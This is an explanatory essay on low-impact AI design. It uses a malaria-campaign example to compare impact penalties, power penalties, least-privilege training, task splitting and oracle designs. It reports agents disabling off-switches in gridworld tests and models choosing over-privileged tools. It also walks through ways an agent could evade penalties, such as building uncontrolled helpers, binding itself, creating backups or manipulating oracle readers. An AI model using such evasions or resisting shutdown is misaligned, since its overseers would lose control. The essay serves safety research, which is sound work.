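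Turner and colleagues suggest, "loosely speaking", that λ can express how wrong the designer thinks the reward is. A designer who was certain that the reward covered everything they cared about would set λ to zero, and one with serious doubts would set it high. Lindner and colleagues describe a related statistical view, in which the penalty represents the designer's prior beliefs and λ controls how far the agent may move from them. This approach doesn't require anyone to score outcomes, but the designer needs some idea of what the reward leaves out to judge how wrong it might be.

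Such a belief doesn't directly give a value for λ either, because λ also converts units of change into units of reward. Turner and colleagues proved that if designers multiply the task reward by a constant, they must multiply λ by the same constant to keep the agent's behavior the same. If the authority doubled its scores to 200 for the organism and 80 for draining, its doubts about the reward would be the same, but the value of λ at which the agent switches between inaction and releasing the organism would rise from 1.67 to 3.33. A general doubt about the reward also gives the authority no reason to prefer 1.7 to 1.6, even though the agent does nothing at 1.7 and releases the organism at 1.6.

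## Granting the resources and power the task needs

An agent can't end malaria in a district without resources, whatever value of λ the designer chooses. It needs money for nets and medicine, lorries to deliver them, clinic records that show where people are falling ill, and enough influence with village leaders that families let its teams in. But money, access and influence are useful for almost any purpose, so an agent that has them can do more damage if its goal is wrong.

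In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Alex Turner defines power as the ability to achieve goals in general. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the model of states, actions and rewards that underlies reinforcement learning.) Money and social influence are power under this definition because people can use them for many ends. The malaria campaign needs both, so a penalty on gaining power discourages the campaign itself, much as a penalty on all change did.

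### Counting gains as well as losses

The best-known penalty of this kind is the one used in Turner and colleagues' attainable utility preservation. It counts gains as well as losses in what the agent could achieve, so it limits how much power the agent gains as well as how much it changes the world.

Suppose the malaria agent might build a laboratory to find out which insecticides still kill the local mosquitoes. Its auxiliary goals are improving crops, purifying water and repairing roads, and it could earn 10 on each if it did nothing. With the laboratory, it could earn 14 on crops, 13 on water and still 10 on roads. The changes add up to 4 + 3 + 0 = 7, and dividing by the total of 30 it could earn if it did nothing gives 0.23. The penalty is therefore 0.23λ, and the agent builds the laboratory only if the laboratory adds more than 0.23λ to its task reward.

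If the penalty counted only losses, it would be zero, because the laboratory doesn't make the agent worse at anything. It would also be zero for ten laboratories, or for control of the district's entire budget.

The result depends on which auxiliary goals the designer picks. Turner and colleagues imagine training an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and keeping these as auxiliary goals when the agent moves on to a more ambitious job. Such an agent would be careful around vases and factory equipment. But influence over a health minister would hardly help it with any of these goals, so it could gain a lot of that influence for almost no penalty. Lindner and colleagues point out that the method still requires someone to specify which tasks the agent might do in future.

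Counting every change also penalizes an agent for giving up power. Under the stepwise baseline, once the laboratory is running, doing nothing means leaving it open, which would let the agent earn 37 in total. Closing it changes that total by 7, for a penalty of 7λ/37, or about 0.19λ. An agent that builds a laboratory, uses it and closes it therefore receives a total penalty of 0.42λ. If only losses counted, the agent would be penalized 0.19λ for closing the laboratory and nothing for building it, so it would have a reason to keep a laboratory it no longer needed. If only gains counted, the agent would be penalized 0.23λ for building and nothing for closing, which seems the best of the three options for a campaign that needs its resources for a few years. The same applies to money, which an agent normally raises in order to spend.

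### The off-switch

Turner and colleagues penalize gains mainly so that people can still stop the agent. If its designers are about to switch it off, the agent might disable the switch and raise its attainable utility on each of the three auxiliary goals from 0 to 10. A penalty on losses wouldn't apply, because the agent has lost nothing.

Krakovna and colleagues tested impact penalties in the off-switch gridworld that Turner and colleagues had built. With inaction from the start as the baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalized for all changes left it alone. This was true whether the researchers measured relative reachability or attainable utility. In Turner and colleagues' own earlier test, the losses-only version of their method also disabled the switch.

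The result depends on some details of the setup. When the baseline was the starting state, every version left the switch alone, probably because disabling it was irreversible. The pattern also disappeared in a different gridworld, where an interrupted agent gets stuck instead of having its episode end. Krakovna and colleagues had no results of their own for the stepwise baseline because their method of calculating rollouts didn't work in this environment.

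Penalizing gains also discourages changes that people want, which is a serious problem when the request is large. The malaria agent's laboratory and a disabled off-switch both count as gains, and the formula distinguishes them only by size (7 units for the laboratory and 30 for the switch in these examples).

A designer could avoid part of this conflict by penalizing people's losses and the agent's gains. When the penalty counted only what people lost, nets and medicine scored best over a wide range of λ. The off-switch test concerns what the agent gains. The combined penalty would not count the benefits of ending malaria, but it would still count the agent's laboratory.

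### Whether agents take more than they need

An agent that needs a laboratory won't necessarily try to take over the health ministry. The idea that it might goes back to a 2008 paper in which Steve Omohundro conjectured that very capable AI systems would seek power because it helps with nearly any goal. In his post, Turner tries to express this mathematically. He measures the power of a state as the best result an agent could get from there, averaged over many randomly chosen goals. If each outcome's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent with only one possible outcome gets 1/2 on average, while an agent that can pick the best of three gets 3/4.

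In one of the post's examples, an agent can have candy now or wait, and if it waits it can choose between a chocolate bar and hugging a friend. Its final outcome lasts forever. If the agent cares enough about the distant future, waiting is best for two thirds of the possible goals, since two of the three final outcomes are available only by waiting. Being switched off is usually one final outcome among a great many, so it is best for very few goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that certain symmetries in an environment are enough to make optimal policies tend to seek power in this way.

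In a 2023 note added to the post, Turner stood by its technical claims but called it "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gives a very unrealistic picture of what reward does. The theorems treat the reward function as the agent's goal, but Turner now thinks reward mostly shapes a system's habits during training, so the finished system need not try to maximise reward. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner wrote of having "misdirected thousands of hours" on such theorems. A follow-up paper dropped the assumption that agents act optimally, and Turner considers it more likely to apply to realistic systems.

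In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts the mathematics but denies that it shows agents will seek catastrophic amounts of power. He says money would help him achieve many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Similarly, an agent with several aims could find power useful without being willing to get it by any means.

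Thorstad also proposes a test of the argument about shutdown. In it, the designer replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, each something like counting sheep. Dreamland offers more final outcomes than the rest of the world, so the theorems imply that most goals would favour going there. If real agents would go there, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If real agents would instead see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same, counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do, and it can't show that they will avoid shutdown either.

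Thorstad notes that language models seem to understand that a goal has limits. When told to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, GPT-4o refused to infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. This is some evidence against the most extreme fears, but a model that refuses an atrocity in conversation may still take somewhat more access than it needs in ordinary work.

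*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) gave eleven models a choice of tools in tasks where a less powerful tool was always enough. Most models still chose an unnecessarily powerful one at a noticeable rate, though Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so less than 10% of the time. The rate rose substantially after a tool failed, because many models quickly switched to a more powerful tool instead of trying another limited one. This is worrying for large tasks, where tools have many more chances to fail.

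*FORTIS* (2026) found that models used more access than their tasks needed in ordinary, non-adversarial conditions, and concluded that this was a general tendency across model families. When a request involved several items, models often chose a tool that covered everything instead of using a single-item tool repeatedly. They also switched to a more powerful tool when the narrower one lacked an optional feature. Similarly, a malaria agent that has to correct 300 village records might ask for control of the whole database.

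Some of this seems to come from a lack of information. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tested models on 544 scenarios under five conditions, some of which showed how much authority each tool carried. This information reduced premature use of overly powerful tools in every model that had a measurable problem, while irrelevant information in the same format did not. The study also tracked whether models finished their tasks, since a model can avoid risky tools by abandoning the task.

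If a label is enough to change a model's choice, that choice probably wasn't part of a determined effort to gain power. But these experiments cover the choice of software tools, and an agent running a campaign could also build up money and influence over several years.

### Separating needed power from excess

Turner's later forum posts on very capable agents keep the penalty on power but change how it works. They start from a conjecture that badly specified goals lead to catastrophe mainly because they give agents a reason to seek power. If so, the designer needs to penalize only gains in power. Under such a penalty, an agent that makes paperclips should improve its factory's efficiency instead of building many factories or copying itself.

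Turner also replaced the auxiliary goals with the agent's own goal. A clever agent might find a way to become much better at its task without becoming measurably better at any auxiliary goal. It can't become better at its task without becoming better at its task. Leaving out discounting and immediate rewards, the new penalty is

λ · max(V_a − V_∅, 0) / (V* − V_∅)

where V_a is how well the agent could expect to do at its task after action a, V_∅ is how well it could do after waiting for a step, and V* is how well it could do after the best available action.

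Suppose the malaria agent could expect a score of 0.50 after waiting, 0.60 after building the laboratory and 0.90 after taking control of the district's budget, the highest-scoring action available. The penalty is 0.25λ for the laboratory (0.10/0.40 × λ) and λ for the budget. Turner chose this scaling because an agent may be able to get from 0.5 to 0.9 by being useful to its designers, but probably has to take power away from people to get from 0.9 to 0.99. In the off-switch gridworld, the new version disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or less, while the original version without rollouts did so at any λ up to 1.

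That is a good result, but from a single gridworld, and readers of the posts raised several objections:

- The penalty discourages investment. An agent that could earn a small reward every day by handing out nets might never build a laboratory that would pay off later, even if the laboratory gave it little power over anyone.
- An agent can break things without becoming better at its own task, so this version doesn't prevent side effects. The designer would still need a separate impact penalty.
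- If the best available action is extremely good, the denominator is large, and other ways of gaining power become cheap.

An agent might also escape the measure by building a helper agent. Turner did not consider the formula ready for use in a very capable system, and accepted that the approach would rule out some requests, such as asking one agent to secure humanity's future by itself. A penalty on power restricts a well-meaning agent as much as a dangerous one. Turner hopes that most realistic tasks have good plans that don't require undue power.

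For large requests, that hope depends on the gap between acceptable and catastrophic plans, which also determines whether a designer can safely raise the impact allowance. The gap is likely to be wide for an agent that answers emails, because that task needs very little power. It is narrower for an agent that must manage a national health budget, because even an acceptable plan involves a lot of power.

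**Measuring people's power.** Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose that the agent should try to increase the power of the people around it. They measure a person's power by how many different goals that person could reliably achieve:

W = log₂ Σ (V_g)^ζ

V_g is the probability that the person achieves goal g if they try, given their limited knowledge and what others are likely to do. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more. If ζ is 2, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. A person who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four different possible results, has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

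The agent then combines these scores in a way that favours equality. In the simplest version, it adds up 1/X for everyone, where X is the sum inside the logarithm, and tries to keep the total low. Two villagers with X = 4 each give a total of 0.5. If one had 7 and the other 1, the total would be 1.14. The agent therefore has a strong reason to protect anyone who has little power left.

This approach judges the malaria agent's resources by how they affect people. A laboratory that helps end malaria would raise the score, because healthy people can do more than sick people. If the agent took over the clinics' budgets and left their staff unable to decide anything, the score would tend to fall. The agent doesn't need to know what any particular person wants, because the measure covers a wide range of goals people might have.

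However, the measure can miss some losses. Krakovna and colleagues had noticed that empowerment, an older measure of control, can stay the same when an agent takes away one option and supplies another, for instance by replacing a dish of sushi with a vase. A measure that treats all goals alike has the same problem. A farmer would be no less powerful by this measure if he lost his land but gained an equally reliable option he didn't want.

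The agent also estimates people's power using its own expected behaviour. An agent that had gathered enormous power could therefore score well if it predicted that it would always be helpful. Heitzig and Potham partly address this by having the agent assume that people plan for the worst action it hasn't ruled out, which gives it a reason to make binding commitments.

Neither this design nor a later one in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) rewards the agent for doing a requested task. Heitzig and Potham expect their agent to follow orders, presumably because people have more power when it does what they ask. But their measure replaces the task reward, so a health authority that only wanted to limit an agent working on malaria would have to work out how to combine the measure with a task reward.

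**Limits for each task.** The authority could instead state what the task needs. Computer security has a long-standing rule of this kind, least privilege, which gives each program only the access its job requires. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, applied it to the training of a small language model. They defined in advance how much power was sufficient for each task, then trained the model not to exceed it. In a follow-up study with 400 tasks, training lowered the rate of such overreach by 6.99 percentage points, and the model kept its earlier abilities. Tu and Tu recommend using such training in addition to permission checks and isolated test environments.

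For the malaria agent, the budget might allow one laboratory, a fixed sum of money and access to case numbers without patients' names. The budget should list each resource separately, because if the authority just exempted the first 7 units of gain, the agent could use the exemption to acquire influence over local officials instead of a laboratory. The authority also has to know roughly what the task will need. This is easy for a file edit, but if the mosquitoes become resistant in the second year of the malaria campaign, the original budget may be too small, and someone will have to decide whether a request for more is justified.

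**Lending power.** The authority can also keep control of the resources and lend them to the agent. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), aims for agents that do not "autonomously seek power", which still allows power that a principal grants and can take back. Suppose the authority owns the laboratory, admits the agent only for malaria work and can lock it out at any time. The agent's attainable utility on crops and water then stays at 10, so the penalty falls from 0.23λ to zero, while the laboratory still helps with malaria. But if the agent could copy the key or persuade the technicians to run other experiments, it could still reach utilities of 14 and 13, and an accurate measure would penalize it as if it owned the laboratory.

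Permissions that are safe separately may also be dangerous together. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines how permissions held by several agents in an organisation can combine, and proposes checking for this before the agents start work. In a malaria campaign, one agent might be able to read patients' records while another can send messages to outside contractors. Neither could leak the records alone, but the first could pass them to the second, which could then send them out. The authority could narrow one of the permissions or require a person to approve each message.

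## Dividing a large task into small steps

The authority could limit how much the agent changes at a time instead of limiting the whole campaign. Suppose no single step may cause more than 10 units of change, wanted or not. The nets and medicine plan causes 55 units in total, so the agent can finish it in six steps, for example by treating one group of villages after another. The organism causes 110 units. If the agent can breed strains that each survive in only one part of the district, it can release the organism in eleven steps, so the cap would slow both plans without preventing either.

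The cap does block a plan that the agent can't divide. If the organism spreads through the whole district from a single release, an accurate inaction rollout assigns all 110 units to that release. But the cap would also stop anyone from opening a finished bridge, because most of a bridge's effects begin when it opens. Whether the cap allows a plan depends on how easily the agent can divide it, which has little to do with harm. Companies exploit the same weakness when they split a project to avoid an environmental review.

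The authority can close the gap by capping the running total. A cap of 60 units permits nets and medicine and blocks the organism, however finely the agent divides the work. But someone then has to know that 55 units are acceptable and 110 are not, which small steps were supposed to make unnecessary. The total must also add up every change as it happens. If it measures only how far the district is from where it would be if the agent had never acted, cure and cancel scores 20 units, and a cap of 50 would permit that plan and forbid nets and medicine.

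An ordinary impact penalty adds up across steps, so eleven steps penalized 10λ each total the same as one step penalized 110λ. When the penalty is based on changes in attainable utility, finer steps can raise the total. If the agent's score on an auxiliary goal goes from 10 to 14 and back to 10, one long step registers no change, while two short steps register 4 units each, for a total of 8. In a comment on *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner tentatively reported a new version that gives the same total however the designer divides the actions.

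The agent also has to keep track of the penalties for its past actions. The post describes an agent that can press a button at a penalty of 0.1 per press for a reward of 0.5. It would never plan more than five presses, but if the button keeps failing and each new plan ignores earlier penalties, the agent could go on pressing forever. Turner's remedy subtracts past penalties from every plan that involves acting. The count restarts after a long period, such as 100 years, so the agent could still gain by delaying an effect until after the restart.

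### Two AIs and an asteroid

Armstrong and Levinstein proposed deliberately dividing a high-impact task between low-impact AIs. In their example, a laser could save the Earth from an asteroid, but a single low-impact AI would not aim it. They therefore divided the job between two AIs, with Alice supplying the x-coordinate and Bob the y-coordinate. Each has a small chance of staying off, and each AI's goal counts only the cases in which the other stays off, even if it is almost certain that the other is on.

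In the cases that matter to Alice, Bob is off and nobody supplies the right y-coordinate, so the laser misses whatever she does. Giving the right x-coordinate therefore changes almost nothing, so she gives it. Bob gives the right y-coordinate for the same reason, and the laser hits the asteroid. If each AI has a 1% chance of staying off, both are on about 98% of the time. Alice's penalty still discourages her from escaping and taking over, because that would change the world even with Bob off.

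A malaria version could use a drug that works only when two compounds are combined. Each AI would design one compound on the assumption that the other was useless. Neither AI would expect its compound to end the disease, but the two compounds together could. Neither would have a reason to check whether the combination is poisonous, because its objective counts only cases in which nobody takes both. The people who combine the compounds would have to check that.

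One reader of the asteroid design objected that people might get the y-coordinate some other way. If astronomers have a 30% chance of working it out themselves, the right x-coordinate raises the Earth's chance of survival by up to 30 percentage points, so Alice may withhold it. Another reader asked why the design needs two AIs, since a designer who can make an AI act on a false assumption could have one AI assume that the laser is broken. Armstrong replied that low impact and a false belief both seem easier to define than "deflect the asteroid without undue impact". This is a better reason for using a false assumption than for using a second AI.

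A third objection seems more serious. Alice plans for a world in which the asteroid hits, so she has no reason to avoid harms that would arise only afterwards. She could start a Ponzi scheme to buy computers, taking money only from people who wouldn't want it back before the impact. Similarly, if an AI assumed the malaria campaign would fail, it would ignore any harm that arises only in a malaria-free district.

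The design also works only if neither AI notices that the other is on. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that two robots that could see each other would have to invent complicated explanations for what they saw, and nobody could predict what they would then do. The design therefore suits sending a single message better than running a campaign that lasts years, in which each agent would see the number of cases falling.

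Even without noticing Bob, Alice could build a robot that gives the right coordinate if Bob is off and does something else if he is on. Her penalty covers only the first case. Armstrong and Levinstein give an extreme example, a rule that does nothing if the other AI is off and starts a nuclear war if it is on, which is low impact by Alice's measure. The rule looks contrived, but they found no easy way to define the difference between contrived and natural concepts.

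Armstrong later suggested a test that uses an imaginary, much more intelligent observer. The observer sees Alice's output and knows that she is assuming some event didn't happen, but not which event. If the observer could work out from the output that the event concerns Bob, Alice would receive a penalty. The hope is that a robot that is safe when Bob is off, and whose program doesn't depend on whether he is on, will probably also be safe when he is on. Armstrong acknowledged that the idea still had flaws.

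### Backups that each count as harmless

Alice and Bob avoid the penalty because each assumes that the other is off, while two agents that serve as each other's backup avoid it because each assumes that the other is on. The table shows how much impact each agent would assign to its own work if the agents together caused 110 units of change.

| How the agents share the job | If each assumes the other is off | If each assumes the other is on |
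|---|---|---|
| Each supplies an essential half | About 0 | 110 |
| Either would do all of it alone | 110 | About 0 |

Neither assumption works for both kinds of sharing. Armstrong and Levinstein recognised that many low-impact AIs could add up to a large impact, and suggested making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist. That would deal with backups, but the same indifference lets Alice and Bob move an asteroid together. They called the suggestion a patch for one problem and said it did not prove that no others remain. Comparing the actual world with one in which neither agent acts gives 110 units in both rows, but the designer then has to know which agents to count together.

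An agent could also create its own backup, as in an Arbital example where the agent builds one during its first round of work. The backup adds almost nothing to the agent's measured impact, because the two together do just what the agent would have done alone. In the next round, each calculates that its own contribution is close to zero.

The designer could make the agent count the backup's effect on later rounds. But an agent that tries to lower its impact across several tasks has new reasons to interfere. Arbital suggests that it might build something to stabilise the weather, so that its later actions disturb less, or try to influence its programmers to give it smaller tasks.

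### Helpers that escape the penalty

Armstrong's forum post *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) describes a related problem in a gridworld. The agent gets its reward when a robot reaches a blue button. Its only auxiliary goal is to get a robot onto a red button, and the sooner it could do this, the higher its attainable utility. The agent starts eight squares from the red button. The penalty counts gains in attainable utility compared with inaction from the start, so it is zero as long as the agent stays at least eight squares away. A short corridor to the blue button passes close to the red one, so the agent takes a long, winding route instead.

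If each step of delay reduces a reward by 10%, the agent's attainable utility is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, at the start, eight squares from the red button, and 0.90 one square from it. Passing that close would therefore incur a penalty of 0.47λ. But the agent can assemble a helper from nearby parts and send it down the short corridor. The agent itself doesn't move, so its attainable utility stays at 0.43 and the penalty at zero.

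This works only if the agent gives up some control. If it could order the helper onto the red button, the helper's position would affect the agent's attainable utility. A penalty on gaining power therefore gives the agent a reason to build a helper it can't fully direct, and the principal may not be able to direct that helper either.

Under the stepwise baseline, an agent that does nothing gets no penalty, so it only has to build the helper without being penalized much and then stop. It can program the helper to do nothing for two turns and whatever it likes afterwards. The measure is calculated as if the agent will go straight to the red button, and a helper that waits two turns can't affect that. Inaction rollouts restrict the helper somewhat. Penalizing losses is more robust, because an agent that gives its legs to the helper can no longer reach the red button itself. Armstrong concluded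 that helpers let an agent become stronger than the penalty allows, but not weaker.

The obvious remedy, including the helper's abilities in the measure, requires a definition of a helper. Armstrong imagines a boulder that rolls past the red button and reaches the blue one. Asking what would happen if the boulder decided to turn makes no sense. But a helper with a fixed program can't turn either, so it is hard to say why only the helper's abilities should count.

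The agent may not need a helper. If it disables its own ability to turn while walking, it can go straight past the red button without becoming more able to reach it. A malaria agent could permanently bind itself to spend the district's health budget only on malaria, then take over that budget. Its scores on crops and water would stay the same even though it now controlled the money. When the authority restricts a laboratory to malaria work, the authority still controls access to the laboratory, but here the agent chooses the restriction and keeps the money.

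If we measured changes to the district itself against inaction from the start, the measure would still include whatever a helper did. Unfortunately, this comparison also favours cure and cancel.

### Checking what each step is for

These tricks all involve actions that an agent concerned only with its task would have little reason to take. A commenter on *Towards a New Impact Measure* gave the example of an agent that could seize control in 100 steps. It builds a device that will delay it by one step unless it pauses at least once along the way. The agent is delayed by one step whether or not it pauses, so at every point its prospects are the same whether it works or waits. It can then take every step towards seizing control without a penalty.

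The post proposes a check called intent verification. For each action, the agent compares how well it could do at its task after acting with how well it could do after waiting. If the action doesn't improve its prospects, the agent gets a penalty of 1.01, which is more than any plan can earn. Delivering nets should pass the check, but building the delaying device or pushing the district's death rate back up after a cure would fail it.

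The check works only if the designer divides the agent's behaviour into small enough steps. A broad action such as "go to the store and buy food" could help overall even if it included an evasive step. For broad actions, Turner suggested letting the agent follow the plan that an unpenalized agent would choose and stopping it when the impact became too large. A commenter objected that this plan might begin with something dangerous.

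Armstrong argued that the check can't separate honest restraint from evasion, because any plan that holds back includes some actions that work against the task. Turner replied that an action, such as making one paperclip, can fall short of the best and still be better than doing nothing. Armstrong answered with the example of a machine that asks how many paperclips to make. The agent says "one", and the machine asks, "Are you sure you don't want more?" Confirming the order is a bad move for an agent that wants paperclips, but it is what a cautious agent should do.

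Another objection is that the check can block useful tasks that take several actions. To judge the first action, the check assumes that the agent will then pursue its task without restraint. An unrestrained malaria agent would release the organism, which would make an order for bed nets pointless, so the order fails the check. Turner accepted that the check would block some good actions, but thought that designers could loosen it. Critics answered that the hard part is allowing useful work without letting the bad behaviour back in, since blocking bad behaviour is easy if the agent may do almost nothing.

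The check can also cause delay. If a plan would work equally well next year, starting now doesn't improve the agent's prospects, so in a fully predictable world the agent waits until the last possible moment. Turner agreed but didn't expect such situations to be common.

The main limitation of intent verification for a large request is that a harmful step can serve the task very well. Releasing the organism earns the full reward of 100, so it easily passes the check. Intent verification can stop an agent from evading its penalty, but the penalty itself must still be well designed.

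### Places to stop

Small steps give people a chance to stop the agent. If it works through six groups of villages and waits after each, the authority can examine the results of each 10 units of change before permitting more. The cap limits how much can go wrong between inspections if the effects appear before the next step and stop growing when the agent stops. A released organism, unlike a bed net, keeps spreading after the agent stops. Waiting also harms people in the remaining villages, who continue to catch malaria.

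Switching the agent off may not be enough, because the machines it has already made can keep running. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Abortable plans*, returns to the self-copying machines that paint cars pink. In an abortable plan, the AI builds every machine, including the copies, to destroy itself quietly on command. Whenever the command comes, the unfinished work and the abort together have as little impact as possible. The malaria agent might design an organism that dies without a nutrient that only the agent supplies, though a mutation could remove that dependence.

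*Towards a New Impact Measure* lists a similar gap among its open questions: an agent's operations may continue after the agent shuts down. It also notes that some low-impact plans have high-impact beginnings. A half-dug drainage channel, for example, could hold standing water where mosquitoes breed. The authority should therefore schedule inspections between villages rather than halfway through a channel.

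Aborting a plan also requires a baseline. Suppose the agent has ended malaria in three groups of villages when the authority tells it to abort. If the agent then tries to make the district as similar as possible to how it would be had the agent never acted, it has a reason to bring malaria back. The authority presumably wants it to remove any organisms it introduced, fill in the channels it dug and leave the villagers healthy.

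## Leaving the decisive step to people

Inspections let people stop an agent that is already working in the district. A stricter arrangement keeps the agent out of the district and lets it produce only a message, such as the recipe for a malaria drug. The authority then decides whether to make the drug and who should take it.

An ordinary impact penalty still discourages this, because an accurate measure would count the end of malaria as an effect of the message. The designer therefore has to change the comparison.

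### Exempting the message

The simplest change that Armstrong and Levinstein proposed is to compare two worlds that contain the same message, O. As before, X is the event that the AI is on, and V is one set of values for the chosen variables:

d = max over V of |P(V | X, O) − P(V | ¬X, O)|

The second probability makes sense only if O could appear with the AI off, so a backup system sends a random message when the AI is off.

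The penalty blocks every way for the AI to influence the world except through its message, O. Suppose O is a drug recipe, and people who read it would have a 90% chance of ending malaria, wherever it came from. That probability is the same in both worlds, so the recipe's effect adds nothing to the penalty. If the AI also copied itself onto outside computers, the copies would be certain to exist in one world and almost impossible in the other, a difference in probability of about 1.

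This confines the risk to the AI's message, which Armstrong and Levinstein warned can still be very dangerous. For example, the AI could send instructions for nets and medicine, worth 90, or for the self-spreading organism, worth 100. If the authority would follow either set of instructions, neither message incurs a penalty, so the AI recommends the organism at every λ.

The random backup creates another difficulty, because the comparison world would probably be one in which somebody had broken into the system. A particular recipe of 1,000 characters, drawn at random from 26 letters and a space, would appear about once in 10¹⁴³¹ attempts. If it did appear with the AI off, tampering would be a much better explanation than luck.

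Armstrong and Levinstein also considered a backup that can write sensibly, such as a person or a chatbot, so that a coherent message would be unsurprising even with the AI off. But if the penalty again covers the message's content, the AI does best by imitating the chatbot perfectly, and people learn nothing that the chatbot couldn't have told them.

### Comparing only the worlds that succeed

Their second design gets around this by exempting success instead of the message. An AI recommends one of a thousand stocks. If the AI is off, the system picks a stock at random. If the chosen stock later outperforms all the others, people announce it. Call this announcement A. With the AI off, A has a 1 in 1,000 chance, and the measure compares only worlds in which it happens:

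d = max over V of |P(V | X, A) − P(V | ¬X, A)|

Suppose the AI picks the winner half the time. Raising the chance of success from 0.1% to 50% adds nothing to the penalty, because the penalty compares only worlds where the pick succeeds and depends on what else differs between them. Suppose the only variable is whether the market crashes, and it crashes in 2% of the worlds where a randomly chosen stock wins. If the AI picks well by studying the companies, that figure stays at about 2% and d is close to zero, but if it ruins the other 999 companies, a crash is almost certain and d is about 0.98. Armstrong and Levinstein call the AI that studies the companies a "probability pump", because it raises the probability of an outcome that people might have reached anyway.

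The 1 in 1,000 chance also limits how strange the result can be. For any event S,

P(S | ¬X, A) ≤ P(S | ¬X) / P(A | ¬X)

because S and A together can't be more likely than S alone. An event that normally has a one-in-a-billion chance therefore has at most a one-in-a-million chance in the comparison world. If the designer adds up the gaps over all combinations and halves the total, a successful AI can raise the chance of S above that limit by at most d.

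Armstrong and Levinstein used the announcement because it is easier to define than becoming rich. They warned against making the announcement the AI's goal, since people might announce success without achieving what they wanted.

If A is an announcement that malaria has ended, this comparison also removes the incentive to cancel the benefits, because deaths have usually fallen and the population has usually grown in the comparison world too.

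But the comparison also depends on how people usually succeed without the AI. Suppose the backup picks one of 1,000 plans at random, and ten of them would end malaria, nine by releasing an organism. An organism is then loose in 90% of the worlds where people succeed without the AI. Recommending an organism raises that to 100%, a difference of 0.1, while recommending nets and medicine lowers it to 0%, a difference of 0.9, so the penalty is smaller for the organism. The authority could refuse to announce success if an organism is loose, but it would then have to think of every other method it objects to.

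The limit on how strange the comparison world can be weakens as success without the AI becomes less likely. If that success has a one-in-a-billion chance, an event that is normally just as unlikely could be certain in the comparison world.

False announcements then become a problem too. Suppose researchers have a shortlist of 1,000 compounds, exactly one of which cures malaria, and a contaminated test leads them to announce a false success one time in a million. If they pick a compound at random, about 999 of every 1,000 announcements are true. But if people could find the cure only by extraordinary luck, their chance of success might be one in 10¹². Only about one announcement in a million would then be true, so in the typical comparison world, people have announced a cure but still have malaria. An AI would therefore incur nearly the maximum penalty for supplying a real cure and almost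 none for supplying a convincing fake.

Armstrong and Levinstein wanted the chance of success without the AI to be "not too low", but they set no minimum. Their design works best when people already have a reasonable list of options and need help choosing.

### Oracles

When the message is exempt, the AI may also have a reason to manipulate its readers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) studied this problem for oracles, AIs that can only answer questions. As a worst case, they assumed that the oracle has unlimited intelligence and that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it. Their "counterfactual oracle" earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer.

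Suppose the authority asks how many malaria cases the district will have next year. Usually, the system switches the oracle off with a reward of zero and then shows people the answer. Occasionally, it hides the answer instead. An automatic scorer waits a year and compares the answer, o, with the true number of cases, F:

reward = −(F − o)² if nobody reads the answer, and 0 otherwise

The oracle can't gain by persuading anyone, because it is already off when people read its forecast. Its best strategy is to give the number of cases expected if nobody sees the forecast.

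Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network as the oracle, which predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the prediction, the companies earned between 0 and 25. When the prediction was public, a company earned 70% of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of the predicted amount. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the oracle predicted 6. The oracle's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on public ones, because actual profits were then 30% higher than its best predictions. An oracle rewarded for accurate public predictions could have predicted 10.5 for the same company and made it come true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

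A forecast that does not account for its own effect is useful as a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because someone acted on them. If the oracle predicts 4,000 malaria cases and the authority then hands out nets, the oracle is not penalized when only 1,000 people fall ill.

Using such an oracle to end malaria is harder, because the scorer must be able to check the answer. If people ask whether a treatment works, they must test it whenever the system hides the answer. They also mustn't ask a second oracle the same question afterwards, because the first might anticipate this and answer as if people would read the second oracle's reply. If they ask the oracle to invent a treatment, a machine would have to make and test something no person had seen.

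Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, chooses from a list of answers that people believe are safe. A choice among 1,000 compounds conveys just under 10 bits of information, far too little to hold instructions for building an organism. People read the answer and act on it before the oracle receives its reward, so they can judge results that no automatic scorer could. When choosing a malaria research project, for example, the authority could fund both the oracle's pick and a random one, then reward the oracle for how much better its pick turned out.

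However, this oracle may choose an answer that comes true only because people believed it. Combining several oracles is also risky. Two oracles that each send 5 bits can together send any of 1,024 messages, and two halves of an answer that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow this only if people can verify the first half before they ask for the second.

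### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories that could explain the available data, and another would use those theories to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. The system would keep no memory between questions, and its training objective wouldn't depend on what happens in the world after it answers.

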